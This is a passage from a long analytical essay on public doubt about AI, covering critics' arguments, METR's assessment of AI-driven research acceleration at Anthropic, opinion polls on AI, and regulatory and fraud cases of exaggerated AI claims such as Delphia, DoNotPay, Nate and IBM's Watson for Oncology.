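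Their main claim about capability is that language models produce likely sequences of words without understanding them. Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller had defended this view in 2020 with a thought experiment. A clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two castaways send each other. One day a castaway writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it can't give a useful reply.

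Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a simple sum and a version of the bear problem, and it did badly at both. Today's chatbots handle both easily. One reply is that the argument assumes models are trained only on text, and companies now also train them on pictures and on feedback about whether an answer worked. Another is that a system can give the right answer without understanding it. That may be true, but then the argument is about what understanding is, and the right answer would still help a castaway fight off a bear.

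In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish generative AI, which they think often works, from software that predicts what will happen to a particular person, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. They think the second kind mostly doesn't work. One study they discuss gave 160 teams of researchers nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of several thousand families and asked them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple formula with four inputs. Better language models don't obviously help, because whether a teenager fails at school may depend on events that haven't happened yet.

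The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. This is mostly a forecast about adoption, so it doesn't conflict with the claim that a model can prove theorems.

| Claim | What it concerns | How far better models bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Language models understand nothing (Bender and Hanna) | Capability, and the meaning of "understand" | They refute many predictions of failure but do not settle the philosophical question |
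| Employers use AI as an excuse to cut pay and worsen jobs (Bender and Hanna) | Labour | Very little, since an employer can do this with good software or bad |
| Companies take writers' and artists' work without permission (Bender and Hanna) | Power and harm | Not at all |
| Software that predicts people's futures mostly fails (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Capability | Little, if the missing information does not exist yet |
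| AI will take decades to transform the economy (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Speed of adoption | Somewhat, because better models may be easier to adopt |

If a reader stops believing Bender and Hanna about what AI can do, that is no reason to stop believing them about labour. Someone who agrees that companies have treated artists badly may just as easily make the reverse mistake and feel that she ought to doubt what the companies' AI can do.

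### Evaluators who work inside the company

All these commentators judge AI mostly from published models and papers. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, has been able to see more. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

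METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based its public estimate on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

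Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions add together, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without its help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace.

An outsider would have had trouble detecting this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump, Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. That explanation is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers, using data on computing power, were confident that faster growth in training compute did not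 account for the acceleration. Marcus had said that generative AI would probably need something besides more data and computing power to improve. He may have been right about that, even though the slowdown he expected did not come.

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. The company's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version called a factor above two plausible, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold in its own safety policy. In an amended securities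 filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic published the lower figure, which counts against the suspicion that the whole finding is advertising, since a company that wanted to exaggerate its AI would not have done so. But the lower figure also made it easier to say that the threshold was still some way off, so Anthropic had reasons to favour either a higher or a lower figure.

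METR does fairly well on the interests test. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it says on its home page that several AI companies give it access. An evaluator that wants to keep such access has a reason to soften its criticism. Still, METR concluded in a May 2026 review (METR, 2026) that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. According to Mowshowitz, the new result also surprised METR's own team, who had not expected much acceleration. Their surprise makes it less likely that they talked themselves into the finding.

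The public still can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. But the removed material includes the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down, so readers have to take METR's word that it found no obvious obstacle. METR also reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's, who have seen the evidence, have significant uncertainty about how to interpret it, much as MacKenzie's missile engineers did about theirs.

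Journalists dropped some of the limits when they shortened the result. In the summary line of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Scripps News reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The line left out that the estimate covered well-specified tasks, which usually have clear answers. Lorica points out that no one knows how well the estimate applies to messier work. It also doesn't show whether a program will do a shop owner's accounts.

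Companies also decide which outsiders can review their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it was giving METR "employee-like access" because it could not publish everything relevant to safety. A month earlier, it had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The terms of review also vary. For a smaller review in October, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it removed nothing.

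In late November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's assessment. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the need to keep trade secrets from being published did not justify withholding them from a parliamentary committee, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

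## What the public believes about AI, and what people learn by using it

Opinion polls are the best guide to what the public believes about AI, but pollsters mostly ask how people feel about it. A shop owner who says AI worries her may think it works alarmingly well, or that companies are selling something that doesn't work. Pollsters can distinguish these views only by asking what people think AI can do or whom they trust.

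### What people think AI can do

The largest poll with such questions comes from an AI company. For *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents judged how well AI could then do each of 14 workplace tasks. They rated it highest for research, where 75% thought it was at least as good as people, and lowest for service and support, where 44% did.

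These figures put an upper limit on how many people doubt AI's abilities. At most 25% rated AI worse than people at research, because Anthropic kept those who skipped a question or answered "don't know" in the total. The 75% who rated it "as good or better" may be an overestimate, because Anthropic counted the top three points of a five-point scale, and people who are unsure often choose the middle. The low score for service may come from experience, since far more people have argued with a company's chatbot than have watched AI do research.

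Academics who were not selling AI found more doubt when they asked about reliability. For *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults about generative AI in October 2025.

| Statement about generative AI systems | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are capable of producing reliable content | 49% | 25% | 26% |
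| Their designers mean them to serve the public's best interest | 29% | 30% | 42% |
| They can tell what is true from what is false | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| They can make the right decisions without human supervision | 22% | 25% | 53% |

Roughly half of these people thought AI could produce reliable content, but fewer than a quarter would have let it work alone. Many of them would presumably accept that a program can help a bookkeeper but reject the claim that it can close a firm's accounts without supervision. Such people doubt a particular claim about what AI can do, and they don't need to remember the hype about the metaverse to doubt it.

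The data company Statista came closest to measuring general doubt when it found in August 2026 that 28% of its American respondents were not convinced that AI is as good as people say. Their answers depend on which claims they have heard, since it is reasonable to doubt that AI will soon cure every disease but not that it can summarise a letter.

### How many people trust AI companies

Only 15% of the people in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how to develop and use AI. Even if all of them also thought AI was as good as people at research, at least 60% of respondents held that view of AI and did not say they trusted the companies. Many people are therefore in a similar position to a restaurant owner who expects an AI program to work well and, for that reason, wants to keep his records away from its maker.

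The 15% comes from a YouGov question about who should decide, so it doesn't measure how many people believe what AI companies say. A person can believe a company's claims and still want somebody else in charge. AI companies also scored only slightly below the federal government and international bodies, at 20% each, and state and local government, at 19%, while independent experts scored 43%. Much of the distrust may therefore be of powerful institutions in general, which failed technology promises would not explain. Still, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and America in which distrust extends to the executives who promote AI.

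Anthropic has an interest in reporting that people find AI capable, but not in reporting that they distrust companies like Anthropic. The use of YouGov's online panel may matter more, because it leaves out people who don't use the internet, and they may well be less impressed by AI.

The survey also complicates Amodei's remark that most people find it deceptive when companies say AI will cure cancer. Respondents picked their three main hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer, more than chose any other hope. People can hope for a cure without believing a company that promises one, but they do not seem to have dismissed the possibility.

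### Present ability and expectations for 2030

In August 2026 Anthropic compared the public's views on AI with those of its own employees. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults from an online panel that people choose to join, and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Yet the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study.

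American workers and Anthropic's staff estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery. The researchers asked only what would be technically possible, so someone who expected employers to adopt AI slowly could still give an early date. The groups also differed on how much of their own work AI would be able to do by 2030. The average estimate was 28% among American workers and 75% among Anthropic's staff.

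The public may be slightly more doubtful than the 39% figure indicates. Park notes that between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and that the researchers left these people out. Including them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff had no "don't know" option, although they could skip a question. Neither detail comes close to accounting for the 52-point gap.

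The public and the staff disagree about forecasts, but the public does not rate AI's present abilities far below the staff's rating. If old hype had made the public doubt AI in general, one would expect a large gap in those ratings too. The disagreement about forecasts could still come from the industry's record, because companies have missed dates much more often than they have sold something that never worked. But it could also arise without any memory of past promises, if people judge the future by what they see around them.

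By August 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little help) were working six hours at Anthropic for every hour its employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Sacher and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public said a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI.

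Anthropic's staff are not neutral, however. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to work there, and staff stand to gain if investors share that view.

The public also had high expectations. The researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model that Anthropic had built, and the median result for the public was 5.4% growth in the American economy in 2030, more than twice its usual pace. For staff the figure was 17.1%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

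Experts outside Anthropic also tend to expect faster progress than the public, but one much-noticed comparison overstates the difference. According to the opening highlights of the public-opinion chapter in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of American work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. The 80% is almost certainly a misprint for 18%. The chapter's main text gives 18% as the median forecast in the underlying survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, and reports a gap of 8.2 percentage points between experts and the public. Even the 90th-percentile forecast was only a little over 40%. The main text also contains a mistake, describing the experts' figure as "rising" from 18% in 2027 to 18% in 2030.

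On one question in that survey, the public was less doubtful than the experts, giving AI a better chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2030.

### Worry, dislike and disbelief

In American polls, worry about AI is far more common than disbelief. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes about AI* (2026) found in June that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited. An AP-NORC poll in October, reported in Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), found that 64% said AI was developing too fast. A Quinnipiac University poll in September found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

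People rarely fear a technology they think is fake. Robert Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, about several Pew surveys. The public's unease came from fears that AI will erode basic human abilities and that nobody can really control it. People with these fears assume that AI is powerful, or soon will be.

Fear of losing a job is harder to interpret. In June 2026, 71% of Pew Research Center's respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Most of them probably think AI will be able to do the work. But, as Bender and Hanna argue, an employer can use poor software as an excuse to cut staff, and an employee who expects that has no faith in the software. The 10% who thought AI would make little difference to jobs, down from 14%, are more likely to be doubters.

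People can also dislike AI while believing that it works. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October survey of more than 7,300 adults by the news site Axios and the polling firm CivicScience. Overall sentiment was negative, at 42 out of 100, yet people expected AI to make the economy grow. In Anthropic's Public Record, nearly half of respondents wanted no AI in their own work, even for tasks such as research at which they rated it most capable. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought AI could do research as well as a person but did not want it used in their own research.

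*Human Purpose in Peril*, a report on a May poll by Elon University (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), found that 16% of adults expected AI never to affect them significantly. This is the nearest thing to plain disbelief in AI's importance, though some of these people may be retired or determined to avoid AI.

Pew Research Center's earlier polls give a rough test of whether broken promises caused the worry. In November 2021, 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. In mid-December 2022, a month after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, the figure was 38%. By the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for eight months, it was 52%, and has stayed between 50% and 52% in each poll since. Concern hardly changed after FTX's collapse, one of the technology industry's most public failures, but rose after AI became more capable and much more visible.

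This timing doesn't refute the broken-promises argument. People might have applied a lesson from cryptocurrency to AI only when AI companies began making large promises too, which also happened in 2023. The polls measured concern, so disbelief could have risen or fallen without showing up in them.

In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, summarised by Stanford HAI, 59% said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said they made them nervous. Both shares had risen since 2024. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, while North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. Ipsos found a similar divide across 32 countries in 2026. Promoters sold cryptocurrency and virtual worlds in Asia too, so exposure to hype alone can't explain why Americans are gloomier. Trust in government may explain more of the difference. In the 2025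 survey, 81% of Singaporeans but only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly.

### What people learn from their own use

Most Americans can now judge chatbots from their own experience instead of relying on what companies say. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Many have learned to be careful. In a survey by Eom and colleagues, 53% said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real, and 74% knew that AI can be wrong even when it gives a definite answer. Only 18% thought a well-written request would always get a true answer.

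A bad answer can damage trust more when it comes from a machine than from a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran five experiments in which people and a statistical model made the same forecasts, such as how well business students had done, based on their applications. Some participants saw the model's forecasts and the true results, some saw a person's, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or the person's.

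The model made mistakes, but it was more accurate than the people. Participants who had watched it work were still less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Participants who had not seen the model err were more willing to rely on it, so they didn't start out hostile to machines. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

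People may lose confidence partly because they expect a person to learn from a mistake and a formula to repeat it. That expectation is sensible for a fixed statistical model. It is less sensible for chatbots, whose makers replace them every few months, although a particular version may well repeat its mistakes until then. The experiments involved numerical forecasts, so the effect may not be as large when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe.

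These results suggest an alternative to the broken-promises explanation. The shop owner may doubt an AI bookkeeper because a chatbot gave her the wrong tax deadline last week, rather than because of a decade of failed technology launches. A pollster would record the same doubt either way.

Personal experience can also make AI look better than it is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models got nearly every easy question right on a single try, but did noticeably worse when they had to get the same question right every time. Someone who asks a chatbot a question only once won't see this inconsistency.

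A small error rate is easy to miss in a short trial. Suppose a bookkeeping program reads 97% of invoices correctly and its errors are independent. It would have about a 74% chance of reading all ten invoices in a demonstration correctly, but only about a 5% chance of reading all 100 invoices in a month correctly. The salesman who gave the demonstration and the shop owner who has to correct about three invoices a month could disagree about whether the program works, even if both describe it honestly.

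The shop owner's own test may also be weaker evidence than she thinks. A 97% reliable program has a 54% chance of reading 20 invoices without a mistake, and a 99.9% reliable one has a 98% chance. A perfect score on 20 invoices therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8, only a little better than the 1.5 she got from the company's announcement. With 200 invoices, the chances would be 0.2% and 82%, so a perfect score would almost rule out the less reliable program.

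This mixture of brilliance and unreliability fits the description of AI that journalists VandeHei and Allen (2026) gave in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*: "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". A person who holds both opinions might tell one pollster that AI is overhyped and another that it is moving too fast.

### Daily users and people who never use AI

People who use AI a lot worry about it less. In Anthropic's Public Record, 54% of those who used AI at work every day feared job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. Among daily users at work, 46% feared that people will come to depend on AI to think for them, compared with 62% of people who never used it at work.

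The survey can't show whether using AI makes people less worried about it, because people choose whether to use it, and those who dread it have a good reason to stay away. About 6% of respondents used AI daily both at work and at home, and nearly two-thirds of this group said they generally tried new technology early, compared with 30% of the public. They also trusted every institution in the survey more than other people did, including ones with nothing to sell them, so they may already have been more trusting before they started using AI.

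Education doesn't explain why these heavy users were calmer. They were more likely than average to have been to college, but Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job losses than those who had not gone beyond high school. Something else about heavy users must explain it, whether their experience with AI or their outlook.

The kind of work people do doesn't fully explain who uses AI either. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that workers in many occupations had adopted generative AI, but that within most occupations and tasks fewer than half had. One accountant may use it while another with nearly the same job doesn't, and the reason could also affect how much each of them worries about AI.

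Studies of people who use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, have linked its use to both worry and optimism about work. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that users whose work had sped up most were more worried about losing their jobs. But in its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) matched survey answers from about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude, and the people who delegated most to it were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Both findings could be true, because employees who finish their work early may wonder whether they are still needed full-time, while managers who hand whole projects to Claude may expect to manage more of them. About 23% of respondents in the Economic Index survey were managers, compared with 7% of American workers, so the survey is weak evidence about workers in general.

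People can also develop new worries by using AI. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 51% of people who used language models said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time, 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on them, and 22% had felt manipulated. Most also reported good experiences. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a lawyer in Israel saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them without it.

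Younger Americans use AI more than older ones, but Eom and colleagues found that 57% of people aged 18 to 25 considered it very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over.

Weekly use of AI rose by 13 percentage points between early 2025 and May 2026, while the share of Americans more concerned than excited about it barely changed. These trends don't show whether using AI reduces concern. Even if starting to use AI made a person 16 points less likely to worry, as the comparison between users and non-users would suggest, 13 new users in every hundred people would lower the national figure by only about two points, which a poll could easily miss. A better test would randomly choose half of a group of non-users to receive a paid subscription and some training, then compare the two halves' concern about AI after a few months.

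### Which model people are judging

A person who tries a chatbot learns what one model can do at that time. Someone who stopped using chatbots in March 2025 has not tried the newer models, which can finish far longer tasks. Their memory may be accurate but still be of little use for judging an announcement made in late 2026.

People using the same brand of AI may also be using different models. According to Anthropic's Economic Index report, Opus, the company's line of more capable models, handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code, a tool mainly for programming, but only 10% of conversations in the ordinary chat app and in Cowork, a tool for office tasks. A programmer and a shop owner discussing "Claude" may therefore be describing different models. People who don't pay usually get weaker models or strict limits on the stronger ones, so people who doubt that AI is worth paying for are less likely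 to see what the best models can do.

People outside AI companies cannot try unreleased models without special access, which METR needed to see that Anthropic's models were improving faster than outsiders could tell from the public ones. When an employee of a leading company talks about what AI can do, she may be thinking of a model that her listeners may not see for months, if ever. So it is a little surprising that Anthropic's staff and the public agreed about AI's present abilities. The staff may have been thinking of released models when they answered, or the public may have picked up a high opinion of AI from the news.

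Suppose a company announces that its best model can close a small firm's accounts. A shop owner thinks there is a 20% chance that this is true and tries it with the company's free app, which makes a mess of her invoices. If the free app would fail like this 90% of the time when the claim was true and 95% of the time when it was false, her belief should fall only from 20% to 19%. She has learned that the free app can't do her accounts, which is useful to know, but she has learned almost nothing about the company's best model.

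Companies can abuse this argument. If they blame every failure on an old or cheap model, no customer's experience can count against their claims. A company can also say it has a better model in the lab when it doesn't. The shop owner has no duty to believe in a system she can't try. The fair response is to treat such a claim as unproved until an independent evaluator has tested the model, and to ask the company which model it means, what it costs and when she can use it.

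### A study of what people remember

The published results of these surveys include no question about which technology promises people remember. Bad answers from chatbots, fear for jobs and a general distrust of institutions could each produce the attitudes the pollsters found, even if past hype had no effect. The surveys can be used to check whether people doubt AI, but the claim that memories of broken promises cause that doubt remains a guess.

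The reminder experiment described in the chapter on broken promises would show whether people doubt AI more just after being reminded of blockchain and robotaxis. It would not show that they think of such examples without a reminder. To test that, researchers would first have to measure memory without mentioning AI. They could ask several thousand people to name things that technology companies had promised in the past fifteen years, including promises the companies kept, and to say what became of each. They would also record how much each person trusted other institutions, such as banks and the government.

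A month later, the researchers would show the same people 20 dated claims about what particular AI models can do. Independent evaluators would already have established that ten were true and ten false. Participants would estimate the probability that each claim was true, and would answer separate questions about whether they trusted the companies, worried about AI or used it.

The false claims are essential because, without them, good judgement can't be told apart from blanket doubt. Suppose people who remember no broken promises give true claims an average probability of 60% and false ones 50%. If people who remember many give 50% and 20%, they doubt more but also judge better, since the gap between true and false claims is 30 points instead of 10. If they give 40% and 30%, the gap is still 10 points, so they doubt more but judge no better, as the broken-promises argument predicts.

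Even that result could mislead, because people who already dislike technology companies may remember more of their failures. The researchers would need a broken promise that people came across without looking for it. They could compare towns where a company announced a robotaxi service and then cancelled it with similar towns the company never mentioned, provided no other company had since started a service in either group. Suppose people in the first group remembered the cancelled service and gave lower probabilities to true claims about AI than people in the second, but trusted their banks just as much. Past hype would then be the most likely cause of the lower probabilities.

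## When doubt protects people from false claims about AI products

Doubt about AI can save people money, whatever its source. A shop owner who turns down a program that doesn't work is better off, even if her only reason was a bad experience with cryptocurrency. Since 2024, American regulators and prosecutors have accused several companies of advertising AI that did not exist or did not work as claimed. Lawyers call this "AI washing", after "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating how environmentally friendly a product is.

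Some of these accusations are better established than others. A complaint or an indictment contains allegations, which the accused may still defeat in court. A settled order contains an agency's findings, but companies usually settle without admitting them, and no judge or jury has tested the evidence.

### Delphia and Global Predictions

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, announced its first two AI-washing cases in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, had told clients that it used their data to train AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia made such claims from 2019 to 2023 without having the technology. In 2021, Delphia told SEC examiners that it had never used clients' data this way, but it kept making similar claims.

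The San Francisco firm Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised forecasts produced by AI. The SEC found both claims false or misleading. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings. Global Predictions said it had since clarified how it described its use of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Fines Two Firms for Bogus Artificial Intelligence Claims* (2024).

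The SEC's announcement doesn't include a figure for what clients lost. Clients could hardly have detected the problem from their returns, because an investment can do well or badly for many reasons unrelated to AI. A sceptical client would have had to ask Delphia for an example of an investment it had made because of its clients' data.

### DoNotPay

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It had started in 2015 by helping people contest parking tickets, which often takes only a standard letter. Later it advertised that customers could sue for assault without a lawyer.

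In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, announced a complaint alleging that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check them. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying this, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order of early 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the case. The order also bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

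The FTC objected that the company had claimed its chatbot matched lawyers without having compared the two. It did not need to prove that the chatbot was worse. Customers can apply the same standard, since asking for a comparison takes no legal knowledge. Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal, tried the service herself in January 2023. She learned from the site that some documents would take hours, and she publicly asked whether software was writing them at all.

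### Nate

Nate promised that its shopping app could buy anything from any online shop with one tap. Albert Saniger, who founded the company in 2018, told investors that its AI could complete purchases "without human intervention" except in rare difficult cases. The company's backers included the well-known venture capital firms Coatue and Forerunner Ventures, according to TechBriefly (2025).

Federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025. They allege in the Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the AI completed "effectively zero percent" of purchases, and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly used his claims to raise more than $40 million, while restricting access to the internal dashboard that showed the real automation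 rate and calling the figures a trade secret.

In 2022, the news site The Information reported that people were doing the work of Nate's AI (Fortune, 2025). Nate collapsed about a year later. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. The law firm Quinn Emanuel described his case in *The First Real Test* (2026) as the first about false AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement.

If the allegations are true, Nate's investors questioned Saniger during their checks on the company, and he lied to them. According to Quinn Emanuel's account of the charges, he claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% and had staff prioritise investors' orders so that the app would seem to work smoothly. An investor who tested the app under her own name would therefore not have discovered the deception.

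A company's payroll can be better evidence of how much work its AI does than the automation rate it claims, because a rate is easier to make up than the salaries of people doing the work by hand are to hide. Suppose an app handles 10,000 orders a day and a worker needs five minutes to place one by hand, which is 96 in an eight-hour shift. If the AI completes 93% of orders, the company needs eight workers to place the other 700. If the AI completes none, it needs 105.

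Matthew Podolsky, the acting US attorney who announced the charges, said that this kind of deception "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs". He was applying the broken-promises argument to investors, but he offered no evidence for it. Investment in AI has grown enormously since 2022, so any such scepticism has not kept investors away. Venture capitalists have seen more failed technology promises than almost anyone, yet some of them still backed Nate.

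### Cases from 2026

Small investors are less likely to see a company's payroll. In August 2026 the SEC settled with GenesisAI, a Miami start-up that planned an online marketplace for AI models. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people, an average of about $1,300 each. The SEC alleged that GenesisAI projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024, although its marketplace never became commercially viable, and that it advertised a waiting list of customers that did not exist. The SEC accused the founder, Archil Cheishvili, of negligence, not deliberate fraud. He settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to pay about $109,000, roughly 2% of what investors put in.

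In other recent cases, there was allegedly no AI product. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC lawsuit against two shell companies whose operators allegedly posed on WhatsApp as advisers from real financial firms, offered trading signals from a nonexistent AI, and took $12.5 million from more than 300 people. These victims lost an average of about $40,000 each, far more than GenesisAI's typical investor could have lost. Calling the firm to ask whether the adviser worked there would have helped them more than knowing about AI.

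Small businesses have been targets too. The FTC alleges that Air AI, a start-up, took about $19 million from entrepreneurs and small firms by making false promises about earnings and refunds, according to CFO Dive.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology was a real product that hospitals used, so it is a better guide to most AI purchases than an outright fraud would be. The Watson computer became famous in 2011 by winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM later sold a version that recommended cancer treatments. A sales representative said it could find "even new approaches" to cancer care.

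A 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, chose what Watson would recommend for each kind of patient. The software looked up articles to support their choice, but did not work out treatments from medical data. Some customers didn't know this. The head of a New Jersey hospital group thought Watson reflected how doctors treated cancer around the world.

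In May 2015, IBM demonstrated Watson diagnosing a real illness in minutes, when doctors and nurses had taken six days, according to a photograph caption in Fortune. A single chosen case is very weak evidence of how well a system works. If a system can solve only 5% of difficult cases and its maker tries 100 of them in advance, there is a 99% chance that it will solve at least one, which the maker can then show to an audience. A system that solves 90% would produce an equally good demonstration, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the audience learns almost nothing about which system it is seeing. Nothing suggests that IBM chose its case this way, but the audience could not have known if it had.

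Routine use was also harder than a demonstration. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse had to spend about 90 minutes a week entering patients' details into Watson. When STAT visited, Watson recommended a chemotherapy that the doctors had already picked. Another hospital, MD Anderson in Texas, spent $60 million on a separate Watson project before shelving it. The project's leader, Lynda Chin, said that medical records had been much harder for a machine to read than anyone expected because of their abbreviations, mistakes and personal shorthand.

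Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with doctors. In an unpublished Danish study, agreement was about 33%, and the hospital decided not to buy the system. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and found that agreement varied enormously. In one Chinese study, Watson agreed with doctors on 96% of 24 ovarian cancer patients but only 12% of 42 stomach cancer patients.

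The figures also depended on what researchers counted as agreement. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". In a study of 1,301 Chinese breast cancer patients, the doctors' choice was in one of the first two groups 69% of the time, but in the "recommended" group only 25% of the time. A salesman could therefore truthfully quote a much higher rate of agreement than a critic.

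Neither number measures how often Watson was right. Doctors sometimes rejected its advice because a drug was unavailable in their country or the patient's insurance didn't cover it. Agreement could also fall when treatments changed. After South Korea's health insurance began paying for newer drugs for advanced bowel cancer, agreement dropped from 64% to 20% because Watson kept recommending the older treatments.

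The best evidence in Watson's favour is that patients whose treatment matched its advice lived longer in several studies. In one study of stomach cancer, these patients survived 30 months on average, compared with 16 for the others. But doctors often depart from standard treatment because a patient is old or very ill, and such patients tend to die sooner whatever Watson recommends. Wu and colleagues point out for bowel cancer that this could explain at least part of the difference.

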